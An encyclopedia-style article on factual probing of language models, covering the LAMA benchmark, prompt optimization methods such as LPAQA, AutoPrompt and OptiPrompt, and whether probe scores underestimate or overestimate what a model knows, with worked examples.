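# Factual probe scores as lower bounds or overestimates of what a language model knows

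## What a factual probe is and how it is scored

A factual probe tests whether a language model can supply or recognise a fact. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. It learns to do this from a large body of writing, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to store some of the facts in that writing. The parameters contain no list of facts that researchers could read directly, so researchers ask the model many short questions with known answers. The probe score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

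Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about what the score measures. Early work read it as a lower bound on latent knowledge, the facts stored in a model's parameters whether or not a given prompt (the text a researcher feeds in) brings them out. A wrong answer about a stored fact is a miss, and getting the model to answer correctly with a better prompt is called elicitation. But researchers also began to tune their prompts on example facts, and a tuned prompt may teach the model, supplying information it needs to answer correctly about facts it had not stored. A correct answer about such a fact is a false positive, as is a lucky guess. Misses lower the score and false positives raise it, so it can underestimate or overestimate what the model knows.

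### Triples and blanks

To test thousands of facts in a uniform format, probes usually represent each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Most of the probes discussed here draw on Wikidata, a free online database that stores statements in this form. A researcher writes a template for the relation, such as "X was born in ____", then replaces X with the subject and leaves the object blank for the model to fill in. The same template works for every fact with that relation. A probe can also use ordinary questions, such as "Where was Dante born?" *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), found 44 datasets in various formats.

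Fill-in-the-blank questions suited the models of the time, because a masked language model learns by filling gaps in text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of these models. Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, replaces most of these with a marker for a hidden word, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the original token a higher probability. The model can use the words on both sides of the gap. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia without its lists and tables (2.5 billion words). The scores that started the dispute came from BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, which has 110 million parameters.

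A sentence like "Dante was born in ____" therefore gives BERT the same task it was trained on, so it needs no further training. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a way to fill the blank. Under top-1 accuracy, which some papers call precision at 1, a fact counts as correct only if the most probable token is the object of the triple. It counts as wrong even if the object is the second most probable token.

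### The LAMA benchmark

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned this idea into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Their interest was partly practical. Building a database of facts from text normally takes a series of programs that find names, link them to entries and classify the relations between them, and each step can add errors. A model that had learned the facts during training might replace the whole series. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact. This definition does not distinguish a stored fact from a good guess, and Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might succeed because it had learned which words tend to occur together.

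LAMA has four parts. One covers births and deaths, another covers common sense, and a small third part reworks 305 questions from a reading test. Later work mostly uses the fourth, T-REx, named after a dataset that automatically matches Wikidata triples to Wikipedia sentences. It has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. Because the facts come with matching Wikipedia sentences, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia, most of them probably appeared in its training data in some wording. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to store or produce the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

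Every answer in LAMA is a single token, though most subjects are longer. Petroni and colleagues chose this limit because producing several tokens requires extra settings, such as how many candidate sequences to keep, and these would blur the measurement. They also had all models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since a model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong answers to avoid. These choices narrow the range of answers. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) observe in *KAMEL* that words found in the vocabularies of several models are frequent words, so the answers to LAMA's geographical questions are mostly countries and large, well-known cities.

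The probe score averages in two steps. The first computes accuracy within each relation, and the second takes the mean over relations:

$$\text{probe score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of relations (41 for T-REx), $n_k$ is the number of facts tested for relation $k$, and $c_k$ is the number of those facts for which the model gives the correct object the highest probability. Each relation has equal weight, so "member of", with 225 facts in the version that later papers use, counts as much as "diplomatic relation", with 996. One fact about membership therefore changes the score more than four times as much as one about diplomacy.

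Some of the BERT-large answers that Petroni and colleagues print show how strict the rule is. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the correct answer. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", it gave "dogs", where the key has "dog". Both count as wrong, just as IBM does for the developer of the Java Development Kit, where the correct answer, Oracle, was not in the top five. Across T-REx, BERT ranked the correct object among its first ten choices in around 60% of cases and among its first hundred in 80%.

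Facts with more than one true object raise a different problem. Petroni and colleagues report removing the other valid objects they knew of from the list of candidates. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, accepted only one answer per fact. Kalo and Fichtel point out that under such a rule, a model that completes "Barack Obama can speak ____" with "Indonesian" gets no credit if the answer key has "English", although Wikidata lists both.

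With handwritten prompts, BERT-base scored 31.1% on T-REx and BERT-large scored 32.3%. A conventional fact-extraction program scored only slightly higher, at 33.8%, even though it was given the sentences that state the test facts and generous help in matching names. Scores varied widely with the kind of relation. BERT-base scored 68.0% on the two relations that pair one subject with one object, "capital" and "capital of". It scored 32.4% on relations where many subjects share an object, such as place of birth, and 24.7% on those where a subject may also have several objects, such as shared borders.

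### Later probes

BERT is now old and small, and probing methods have changed as models have changed. Most current language models write text from left to right rather than filling gaps in the middle. Kalo and Fichtel built the KAMEL benchmark for these models. It covers 234 Wikidata relations, accepts alternative names and answers of any length, and first shows the model a few solved questions to demonstrate the answer format. Their best reported F1 score on KAMEL was 17.62%, against 52.90% on LAMA. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.) Part of the gap comes from LAMA's easy, frequent answers.

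BEAR, a probe that Wiland and colleagues released in 2024, works for both types of model. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) explains that, for each fact, the probe writes out one full sentence per candidate answer and treats the sentence the model gives the highest probability as the model's choice. According to *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), BEAR also avoids the one-token limit and the lopsided distribution of answers in earlier probes.

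Newer probes still use fact triples but ask questions instead of having the model fill in a blank. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) defines a fact by a subject and an object, and tests frontier models with short, variously phrased questions that go from subject to object and from object to subject. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) turns Wikidata facts into 18,486 multiple-choice questions with an explicit "I don't know" option. The 18 openly downloadable models it tested scored between 6.58% and 57.59%, compared with 8.64% for random choice.

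### Four ways to obtain a prompt

The template is the easiest part of a probe to vary, and between 2019 and 2021 four research groups each used a different method to obtain templates.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand.

Jiang and colleagues generated many candidate prompts and kept the best. They mined Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and used the connecting words as a prompt, or paraphrased an existing prompt by translating it into German and back. Their collection is called LPAQA.

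*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that uses the model to search for a prompt. The program places a few filler tokens after the subject and replaces them one at a time. It chooses which words to try using gradients, which estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the probability of the correct answers.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. A model first converts every token into a vector, which for BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers. The paper's method, OptiPrompt, trains vectors of this kind directly, producing a soft prompt that can't be read as text.

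Mined, searched and vector prompts are all optimized prompts, meaning that someone chose or trained them to raise accuracy on a set of example facts. These facts come from the same relations as the test but do not overlap with it. Jiang and colleagues assembled a separate set from Wikidata, with an average of about 950 subject–object pairs per relation. Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test. Zhong and colleagues reused that collection, with 800 facts for training and 200 for checking progress. Because of this separation, an optimized prompt cannot score by memorising test answers, and for a while that seemed to be enough protection.

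The table gives each group's prompt for the relation "country of citizenship", with the overall score on T-REx for BERT-base.

| Source of the answer | Prompt for "country of citizenship" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, no language model | none | 22.0% |
| Handwritten prompt | X is ____ citizen | 31.1% |
| Mined or paraphrased prompt (LPAQA) | X is a citizen of ____ | 34.1% |
| Word-by-word search (AutoPrompt) | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ____ | 42.2% |
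| Trained vectors (OptiPrompt) | X, vector, blank, vector; the vectors start from "is" and "citizen" | 48.6% |

### Reading the series

These scores date from 2019 to 2021 and are for a model from 2018. They matter today because of the argument they started. Several of them need explanation.

The 22.0% in the top row is the score for giving the same object for every subject of a relation, without using a model. It can be this high because a single object is very common in some relations. Jiang and colleagues found, for example, that more than half of the objects for "native language" are French. Strictly, the majority answer is the object that occurs most often for a relation in the example facts. Petroni and colleagues instead took the most frequent object from the test facts themselves, so no other constant answer can score higher than 22.0%. When Zhong and colleagues picked the constant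 answer from the example facts, the score was 17.3%. Either way, a rule that ignores the subject can achieve a large part of BERT's 31.1%. Some other models of 2019 scored lower than this rule. ELMo, an older design, scored 7.1% at best.

LPAQA's 34.1% is for the best single prompt per relation. Jiang and colleagues reached 39.6% by combining up to 40 prompts and tuning their weights on the example facts. Shin and colleagues reported 42.9% for AutoPrompt with five search tokens and 43.3% with seven. The 42.2% comes from Zhong and colleagues, who reran the published five-token prompts and suspected that a difference in the word list explained the small gap from 42.9%.

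The measured gain from a better prompt also depends on how the scores are averaged. Jiang and colleagues computed a second score that gives every distinct object equal weight within its relation, so French counts once among the native languages instead of hundreds of times. On this stricter score, the constant answer falls from 22.0% to 2.2% and the handwritten prompts fall from 31.1% to 22.8%. The best single prompts, which had gained three points on the usual score, also get 22.8%, so they no longer beat the handwritten ones. The gain therefore probably came largely from frequent objects, although this does not settle whether BERT held those facts.

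The scores also did not rise on every relation. On the two relations about capitals, the handwritten prompts still have the highest score of the series at 68.0%, compared with 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 59.6% for OptiPrompt. The large gains came from relations in which many subjects share an object, where a frequent answer is also more likely to be correct.

Shin and colleagues took the jump to more than 42% as a sign that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested. Zhong and colleagues then raised the score from 42.2% to 48.6%, or by roughly 2,200 correct answers, but were less sure that their gain showed the same thing. Two years later, Youssef and colleagues still judged it unclear whether optimized prompts score better because new knowledge leaks from the prompt into the model. Some of the 6.4-point gain may therefore come from the trained prompts rather than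 from what BERT already knew.

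## The argument that a score is a lower bound

The lower-bound interpretation goes back to the paper that introduced LAMA. Petroni and colleagues noticed that, for some relations, some other templates produced more correct answers than their own and others produced fewer. They concluded that they were "measuring a lower bound for what language models know" and defended this by analogy with databases. A database stores each relation under a single identifier. If the identifier is "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the user gets nothing and accuracy is zero, even though the database contains the facts.

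Jiang and colleagues extended the claim to any single prompt. They argued that a model may have learned Obama's birthplace from the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and still fail on "Barack Obama was born in ____". In one of their examples, BERT ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by ____" but correctly ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by ____". They therefore searched for better prompts, which raised the score from 31.1% to 39.6%, and called the result a "tighter lower bound".

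Qin and Eisner (2021) made the strongest version of this argument in *Learning How to Ask*. They compared language models to young children, whose answers depend heavily on how an adult words the question. Their trained mixtures of soft prompts brought BERT-base to 50.7% on T-REx, and they wrote that language models "know more than we realized" and that "We just had to find the right ways to ask." *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) argues more briefly that a LAMA score can only be a lower bound because a relation usually has more than one wording.

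### Three premises

All these versions start from the same observation, that a poor prompt can hide a fact the model holds. This shows that a score can be too low. A lower bound also requires that the score cannot be too high, and for that the argument needs more than the observation. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. A correct answer shows that the model holds the fact.
2. The prompt carries no information about which object belongs to which subject.
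3. A wrong answer may be the prompt's fault.

The lower bound follows from premise 1. If every correct answer stands for a stored fact, a model that answers 311 of 1,000 questions correctly holds at least 311 of the facts. Premise 2 supports premise 1 by excluding prompts that supply the object, since these can produce a correct answer whatever the model has stored. Premise 1 can still fail, because a model can also guess correctly without help from the prompt. Premise 3 adds only that the true number may be higher than 311.

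The further conclusion, that the best prompt gives the tightest estimate, requires premises 1 and 2 to hold for every prompt compared. Every score is then at or below the true value, so the highest score is the closest to it. If the premises fail for some prompts, the scores from those prompts may be above the true value, and a researcher who keeps the highest score will tend to pick one of them.

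The database analogy makes premise 1 seem more plausible than it is. A correct answer from a database always reflects a stored fact, because a database returns only what someone has entered, but BERT ranks some token first whether or not it has stored anything relevant. Jiang and colleagues note that a language model, unlike a database, offers no guarantee of correctness, but they do not apply this point to the lower bound.

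Jiang and colleagues also computed how often at least one of their prompts gave the right answer, and for BERT-base the best collection reached 52.6%. If premises 1 and 2 held for all the prompts, this would be a much tighter lower bound than 39.6%. But each extra prompt also adds a chance of a lucky guess. Suppose each of 40 prompts had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer for a fact the model does not hold. At least one prompt would then succeed on about 33% of such facts. Jiang and colleagues used the 52.6% only as a ceiling on what a better way of combining their prompts could achieve.

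### Why tuned prompts seemed safe

Premise 2 is easy to accept for a handwritten template such as "X was born in ____", because the template uses the same few words for every subject and its author can write it without looking at any facts. The premise is harder to accept for an optimized prompt, because example facts have shaped it. Researchers had two reasons to accept it anyway.

Shin and colleagues inferred that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model knows, partly because it adds few parameters. They contrasted prompts with probing classifiers, which are small programs trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. A classifier has parameters of its own, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model contains.

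By a rough count, AutoPrompt's five search tokens can carry at most 74 bits of information per relation, since they come from a vocabulary of about 30,000. That is far too little to list a thousand birthplaces. But picking out one of LAMA's 21,000 possible answers takes only about 14 bits, so the prompt could still favour the majority answer. By comparison, a soft prompt of five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation.

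The other reason was that the example facts and the test facts do not overlap, so a tuned prompt could give answers away only if facts about some subjects helped predict facts about others. Zhong and colleagues spell out the assumption behind earlier work, that facts with the same relation are independent of each other. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help you guess where John Donne was born. They contrast this with knowledge base completion, in which researchers deliberately infer one fact from others, such as Obama's nationality from his birthplace, Honolulu, and the fact that Honolulu is in the United States.

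This is plausible for Dante and Donne but doubtful for a whole relation, because a thousand example facts show which objects are common, and this helps in guessing the answer for any subject. Someone who has seen how common French is among the native languages can answer "French" for a stranger and will usually be right. Shin and colleagues apparently saw a risk of this kind, since they discarded prompts that contained proper nouns or correct objects. Zhong and colleagues later showed that tuned prompts do exploit such regularities.

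Qin and Eisner started some soft prompts from random vectors, which express no question. On T-REx with BERT-base, these prompts scored 0.7% before tuning and 48.1% after, close to the score of prompts that had started from real wording. Qin and Eisner took this to mean that the knowledge is easy to elicit. But everything useful in such a prompt came from tuning on the example facts, so 48.1% is a lower bound only if those facts contained very little information about the test facts. Qin and Eisner also ran a harder test in which no object appeared in both the tuning facts and the test facts, and they report that soft prompts still helped somewhat.

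### Misses against false positives

A little arithmetic shows when a score is in fact a lower bound. Let $k$ be the share of tested facts that the model holds. Let the miss rate $m$ be the share of held facts that it gets wrong, and let the false-positive rate $f$ be the share of the remaining facts that it nevertheless gets right. The probe score $S$ is then

$$S = k(1-m) + (1-k)f$$

The term $k(1-m)$ counts correct answers on facts the model holds, and $(1-k)f$ counts correct answers on facts it does not hold. Subtracting $k$ from both sides gives

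$$S - k = (1-k)f - km$$

So the score is at most $k$ only if $(1-k)f \le km$, meaning false positives do not outnumber misses. Premise 1 amounts to setting $f$ to zero, so the condition always holds. With enough misses, it can also hold when $f$ is above zero, so a score can be a lower bound even when some correct answers are guesses.

All the rates in this example are invented. A model holds 300 of 1,000 tested facts, so $k = 0.30$, and we probe it with two prompts.

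| Prompt | Miss rate $m$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Correct, fact held | Correct, fact not held | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.05 | 210 | 35 | 0.245 |
| Tuned | 0.10 | 0.25 | 270 | 175 | 0.445 |

The tuned prompt scores 0.20 higher than the plain prompt. Of this gain, 0.06 comes from known facts that the plain prompt failed to elicit, and 0.14 comes from false positives. Someone who treated the tuned score as a lower bound would conclude that the model holds at least 445 facts, when it holds 300. The plain prompt's score is 0.055 too low and the tuned prompt's is 0.145 too high, so the plain prompt gives the better estimate.

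Better elicitation also makes the bound easier to break, because it reduces the misses that keep the score below $k$. With the plain prompt's miss rate, $f$ could rise to about 0.129 before the score exceeded $k$. With the tuned prompt's miss rate, the limit is about 0.043.

A score can equal $k$ and still misclassify many individual facts. If $m$ is 0.30 and $f$ is about 0.129, the score is 0.30, but 90 of the 300 correct answers are on facts the model does not hold, and the model answers wrongly on 90 facts it does hold.

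In the extreme case, the score contains no information about $k$. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer "French" for every subject, 60% of the correct answers are French, and the model holds the French facts as often as the others. Then $m$ is 0.4, $f$ is 0.6 and the score is 0.6, whether the model holds every fact or none.

These rates will differ between relations, since guessing is easier when one object is common. The formula still applies to a score averaged over relations, such as a T-REx score, if $k$, $m$ and $f$ are suitably weighted averages.

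### Working back from a score

A researcher knows $S$ and wants $k$. Solving the formula for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{S - f}{1 - m - f}$$

as long as $m + f$ is less than 1. The answer depends on two rates that the score does not reveal. For OptiPrompt's score of 48.6%, different invented rates give very different results:

| Miss rate $m$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Share of facts held $k$ |
|---|---|---|
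| 0 | 0.2 | about 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | about 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0 | about 0.69 |

The same score is therefore consistent with a model that holds about a third of the facts and with one that holds more than two thirds. The score is too high by 13 points in the first row and by less than one point in the second, and it is a lower bound in the last two.

Comparing two prompts on the same model also does not show whether a score is too low or too high. BERT-base scored 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. Suppose it holds 40% of the facts. A miss rate of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would then give the handwritten score to within a fraction of a point, and rates of 0.10 and 0.21 would give the OptiPrompt score. More than half of the gain would be false positives, and 48.6% would be an overestimate. If BERT-base instead holds 60% of the facts,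 rates of 0.50 and 0.03 fit the handwritten score, and rates of 0.20 and 0.015 fit the OptiPrompt score. The whole gain would then come from facts the model holds, and 48.6% would still be too low. These rates are also invented, but the two scores cannot rule out either case without separate evidence about misses or false positives.

### Three senses of "know"

The formula also requires a clear definition of what it means for a model to hold a fact. Researchers have used at least three, and the choice among them changes the value of $k$ and sometimes the direction of the bound.

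Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a LAMA-style test needs only one wording that works. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally defines a fact as being in the model's parameters if, for at least one question that expresses it, the model gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold. This definition suits the lower-bound argument because a model that fails on one question may still answer correctly when the question is worded differently.

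The difficulty is deciding which prompts to allow. A prompt that contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" will draw "Florence" from any model that can copy, so with no restriction nearly every fact would count as known. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) restricts the prompts by meaning. Its method starts from an ordinary question $Q$ with answer $A$ and searches for the prompt $X$ that minimises

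$$L(X, A) + \lambda R(X, Q)$$

Here $L$ is a penalty for failing to produce the answer, $R$ measures how far the prompt has moved from the question in meaning, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search uses the correct answer to the fact being tested, so premise 2 depends on the penalty $R$ being strong enough to keep hints out of the prompt.

Under Petroni and colleagues' definition, any correct prediction counts as knowledge, so premise 1 is automatically true. Philosophers, however, have generally wanted to exclude lucky guesses. Among those whose accounts Fierro and colleagues review, Sartwell treats knowledge as true belief but denies that a guess is a belief, and Nozick requires a justification, which a guess lacks.

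**Answering under every phrasing.** A stricter definition requires the right answer however the question is worded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses both standards under different names. A model "encodes" a fact if it can usually complete the fact or answer a question about it in at least one of two tests that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the object. It "knows" the fact if it usually answers all four short questions about it correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the benchmark's facts, but when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, they do not know 26–34%.

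Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the choice of phrasing matters for BERT. They collected 328 phrasings for 38 T-REx relations and, for each relation, let the model choose only among the objects that occur with it. This is easier than LAMA's task, so their scores are higher.

| What counts as knowing | BERT-large | Always the majority answer |
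|---|---|---|
| Correct under at least one phrasing | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| Correct under the original LAMA phrasing | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Correct under every phrasing | 29.5% | 23.1% |

The 48.1% is a lower bound on the share of facts BERT-large gets right under at least one phrasing, and an upper bound on the share it gets right under every phrasing. Any fact it gets right under every phrasing is also right under the original, and any fact it gets right under the original is right under at least one. On the strict definition, premise 1 fails even without guessing or teaching, because a correct answer to one phrasing does not guarantee a correct answer to another. Premise 3 also fails, because a single wrong answer shows that the model does not know the fact.

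Strict tests still allow false positives, however. A rule that always gives the majority answer is perfectly consistent, so it still scores 23.1% on the strict test, 6.4 points below BERT-large. RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type, scores only 16.4%. BERT-large gave no correct answer under any phrasing for about a third of the facts. Because the test included so many phrasings, Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had not stored a large part of T-REx. Their inference limits premise 3, since a wrong answer may be due to the prompt, but this explanation becomes weaker as the number of reasonable prompts grows.

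**Ranking the right answer first.** Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object to judging a model by a single generated answer. The output can change with the wording of the question and with the procedure that picks each word. Because that procedure often chooses one word at a time, a model may produce a wrong answer even though it gives the complete right answer a higher probability. They instead compare every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

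$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

A model's knowledge of a fact is the average of $K_q$ over the possible phrasings of the question. That knowledge is perfect only if the model ranks every pair correctly under every phrasing. The result also depends on the method of scoring answers, such as the probability the model gives them.

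For example, BERT-large ranked Rome just ahead of Florence as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Among these five cities, the correct answer, Florence, ranks above three of the four wrong ones, so $K_q$ is 0.75, although top-1 accuracy gives no credit. A random ranking would average 0.5, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks.

Under this definition, the share of generated answers that are correct can underestimate what a model knows, because the model may rank the right answer first but generate a different one. The share can also be an overestimate, since a model that answers correctly under one phrasing may rank a wrong answer first under another.

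## Known facts that a prompt fails to draw out

Premise 3 of the lower-bound argument, that the prompt may have caused a wrong answer, is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher asks for the same facts in different ways and looks for facts that the model gets right with one wording but not another. It is harder to tell how many of the extra correct answers are facts the model already held.

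### How LPAQA finds better wordings

Jiang and colleagues mined candidate prompts for LPAQA from Wikipedia sentences and paraphrased existing prompts. Keeping only the words between subject and object fails on "The capital of France is Paris", because the informative word, "capital", comes before the subject. For such sentences, they used a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, and kept the phrase spanning the shortest chain of dependencies from subject to object. In this example, that phrase is "capital of X is ____". Adding these prompts raised the best score for mined prompts alone from 36.9% to 38.9%.

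Jiang and colleagues paraphrased prompts by using a translation program to produce seven German versions of each prompt and translate each version back into seven English ones. They ranked the 49 results by the probability of the whole round trip and kept the best. This can turn "X shares a border with ____" into "X adjoins ____".

To combine up to 40 prompts for a relation, they gave each possible object $y$ for a subject $x$ the score

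$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th prompt and $w_i$ is its weight. Because the formula adds logarithms, an object that a single prompt makes very unlikely loses a lot of ground, so the winner is usually an object that all the prompts find plausible. The weights can be equal, or training on the example facts can set them. The table gives the scores for BERT-base, which gets 31.1% with handwritten prompts.

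| How the prompts are used | Handwritten and paraphrased | Mined and handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Equal average of the best three | 35.8% | 35.9% |
| Equal average of the best five | 36.6% | 35.1% |
| Trained weights | 37.3% | 39.6% |

In the mined collection, nearly half of the rise from 31.6% to 39.6% came from training the weights. Trained weights can favour good wordings, but they can also favour prompts that lean towards common answers. For the relation "religion", training gave 19% of the weight to "____ tirthankara X", which hints at Jainism because a tirthankara is a Jain spiritual teacher. Weights trained for BERT-large also worked slightly better on BERT-base (40.1%) than BERT-base's own weights did. The weights therefore capture something that is not specific to one model, but this could be either good wording or a lean towards common answers.

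### A wording that scores zero

In the per-relation scores that Zhong and colleagues report, three of the 41 relations account for practically all of the single-prompt gain from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the gains and losses on the other 38 nearly cancel out. The last column of the table covers only the harder facts, which control models could not predict after training on the example facts.

| Relation | Test facts with the majority answer | All facts, handwritten → LPAQA | Harder facts, handwritten → LPAQA |
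|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 10% | 0.0% → 41.5% | 0.0% → 31.9% |
| Religion | 54% | 0.6% → 59.8% | 1.4% → 35.6% |
| Position played on a team | 42% | 0.5% → 23.7% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

The handwritten prompt for citizenship is "X is ____ citizen". For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT filled the blank with "Danish". An adjective fits the sentence better than a country name, but the answer key contains only country names, so BERT got none of the 966 facts right. With "X is a citizen of ____" it got about 400 right. The first score doesn't show which of these facts BERT holds, because any fact it holds counts as a miss. In the notation of the previous section, the miss rate $m$ is 1, so a score of zero is compatible with any $k$ up to 1.

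BERT is unlikely to have learned much from the new wording, which contains no country name. Choosing one prompt out of about 40 can pass on at most 5.3 bits of information about the example facts. Around 240 of the correct answers were on the harder facts. Some of these may still be guesses, since a name often suggests a nationality, but much of the gain probably comes from facts that BERT knew and the first prompt failed to draw out. BERT still got Evensen wrong under the better wording, answering with a country but the wrong one, "Sweden".

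The gain on positions has a different explanation. Replacing "X plays in ____ position" with "X plays at ____ position", an even smaller change in wording, raised accuracy by 23.2 points. Jiang and colleagues cite this as an example of how brittle the models are. But almost all of the new correct answers were on facts that the control models could also predict, in a relation where "midfielder" is the majority answer. The better preposition got BERT to name positions, and it named a common one, but this brought out almost nothing about individual players whose position was harder to predict.

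Religion falls between the two. Always giving the majority answer would score 54%, so most of the jump to 59.8% could have come without any knowledge of the subjects. The rise on the harder facts, from 1.4% to 35.6%, is better evidence that a prompt can miss facts the model knows.

### Counting a fact if any prompt works

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, repeated the comparison with many more prompts and newer models. Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, covers LAMA's 41 relations but is built from a version of LAMA that omits facts whose answers are easy to guess from the subject's name. They wrote five templates per relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and had people check the results. This gave 100 templates per relation and, with alternative names for the subjects, an average of about 260 prompts per question.

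They computed accuracy in three ways: for an average prompt, for the best template in each relation, and across all prompts, counting a fact as correct if any prompt succeeded. They tested the newer models both with an instruction alone and with four solved examples from the same relation and template.

| Model | Solved examples | Average prompt | Best template | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
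| BERT-large (whole-word version) | 0 | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 0 | 33.9% | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Phi3-small | 0 | 42.6% | 68.3% | 86.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 4 | 66.2% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| Phi3-small | 4 | 66.1% | 71.8% | 83.5% |

Without examples in the prompt, a researcher using an average template would report that Llama3-8B knows a third of the facts, while one using the best template for each relation would report 71%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues chose the best template by its accuracy on the test facts and also used whichever name for the subject worked best for each fact.

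The effect of the examples depends on where they come from. Llama3-8B's score rose from 34.3% to 52.1% with four examples drawn at random from all the relations. These examples contain very little information about the objects of the relation under test. They mainly show the model what kind of reply to give, and the share of one-word replies rose from 16% to 81%. Most of the 18-point gain therefore probably comes from facts that the bare instruction had failed to elicit. Examples from the same relation, in other wordings, raised the score to 68.7%. This further gain is harder to interpret because the examples show whether the answer should be a city or a country, and may also suggest which answers are common.

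Adding the examples barely changes the any-prompt figure, which falls slightly for all three newer models. So the examples let more of the prompts draw out the facts, but they did not increase the number of facts that at least one prompt could draw out. Zhao and colleagues treat the any-prompt figure as an approximate upper limit on what the models contain.

### Lucky hits

Counting any success also collects lucky guesses, as the earlier example with 40 prompts showed. In general, if each of $N$ independent prompts has a chance $p$ of being right about a fact the model does not hold, the chance that at least one succeeds is

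$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, a model that knew none of the facts would still appear to know 64% of them. With 100 prompts, it would appear to know 99.4%.

Independence is an extreme assumption. If a model makes the same wrong guess under every wording, extra prompts don't raise its rate above 5%. The 100 templates in MyriadLAMA derive from five, so many of them probably elicit similar guesses. The true inflation lies somewhere between full independence and identical guesses.

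The any-prompt count probably includes more than a few correct answers given without knowledge of the subject, because templates differ in the answers they favour. Zhao and colleagues measured this by replacing the subject with meaningless text. For the relation "instance of", the probability of "science" averaged 8.3% across the templates, but it was 52.8% for "____ contains X as one of its elements". A template with a strong default answer will be right on every fact that has that object, and a template with a different default will add other facts to the count. If the defaults of 100 templates together covered 40% of the test facts, the any-prompt count could reach 40% with no knowledge of any subject. The scoring of the newer models adds to the risk, since a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, and MyriadLAMA accepts several objects for some questions.

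A researcher can require more than one success before counting a fact as known, but this misses more of the facts that the model holds. The next table assumes 20 independent prompts, with invented success rates per prompt of 5% for a fact the model does not hold and 20% for a fact it holds but most wordings fail to elicit.

| Correct answers required out of 20 | Fact not held, counted as known | Fact held, counted as known |
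|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% |

Requiring five successes removes nearly all the lucky hits, but it also discards most of the facts that are hard to draw out, which the many prompts were meant to find. It also doesn't exclude a default answer that many templates share.

The any-prompt scores in MyriadLAMA cannot serve as lower bounds on what a model knows. Llama3-8B scores 34% with an average prompt and 88% when a correct answer to any prompt counts. Average prompts clearly miss many facts the model knows, but an unknown share of that gap comes from false positives.

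### Prompting with the original passage

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a single prompt instead of many. The prompt is the passage where the fact probably appeared in the model's training data, which should make recall especially easy. If the model can complete the passage but can't answer a short question about the same fact, the question seems to have failed to draw out something the model knows.

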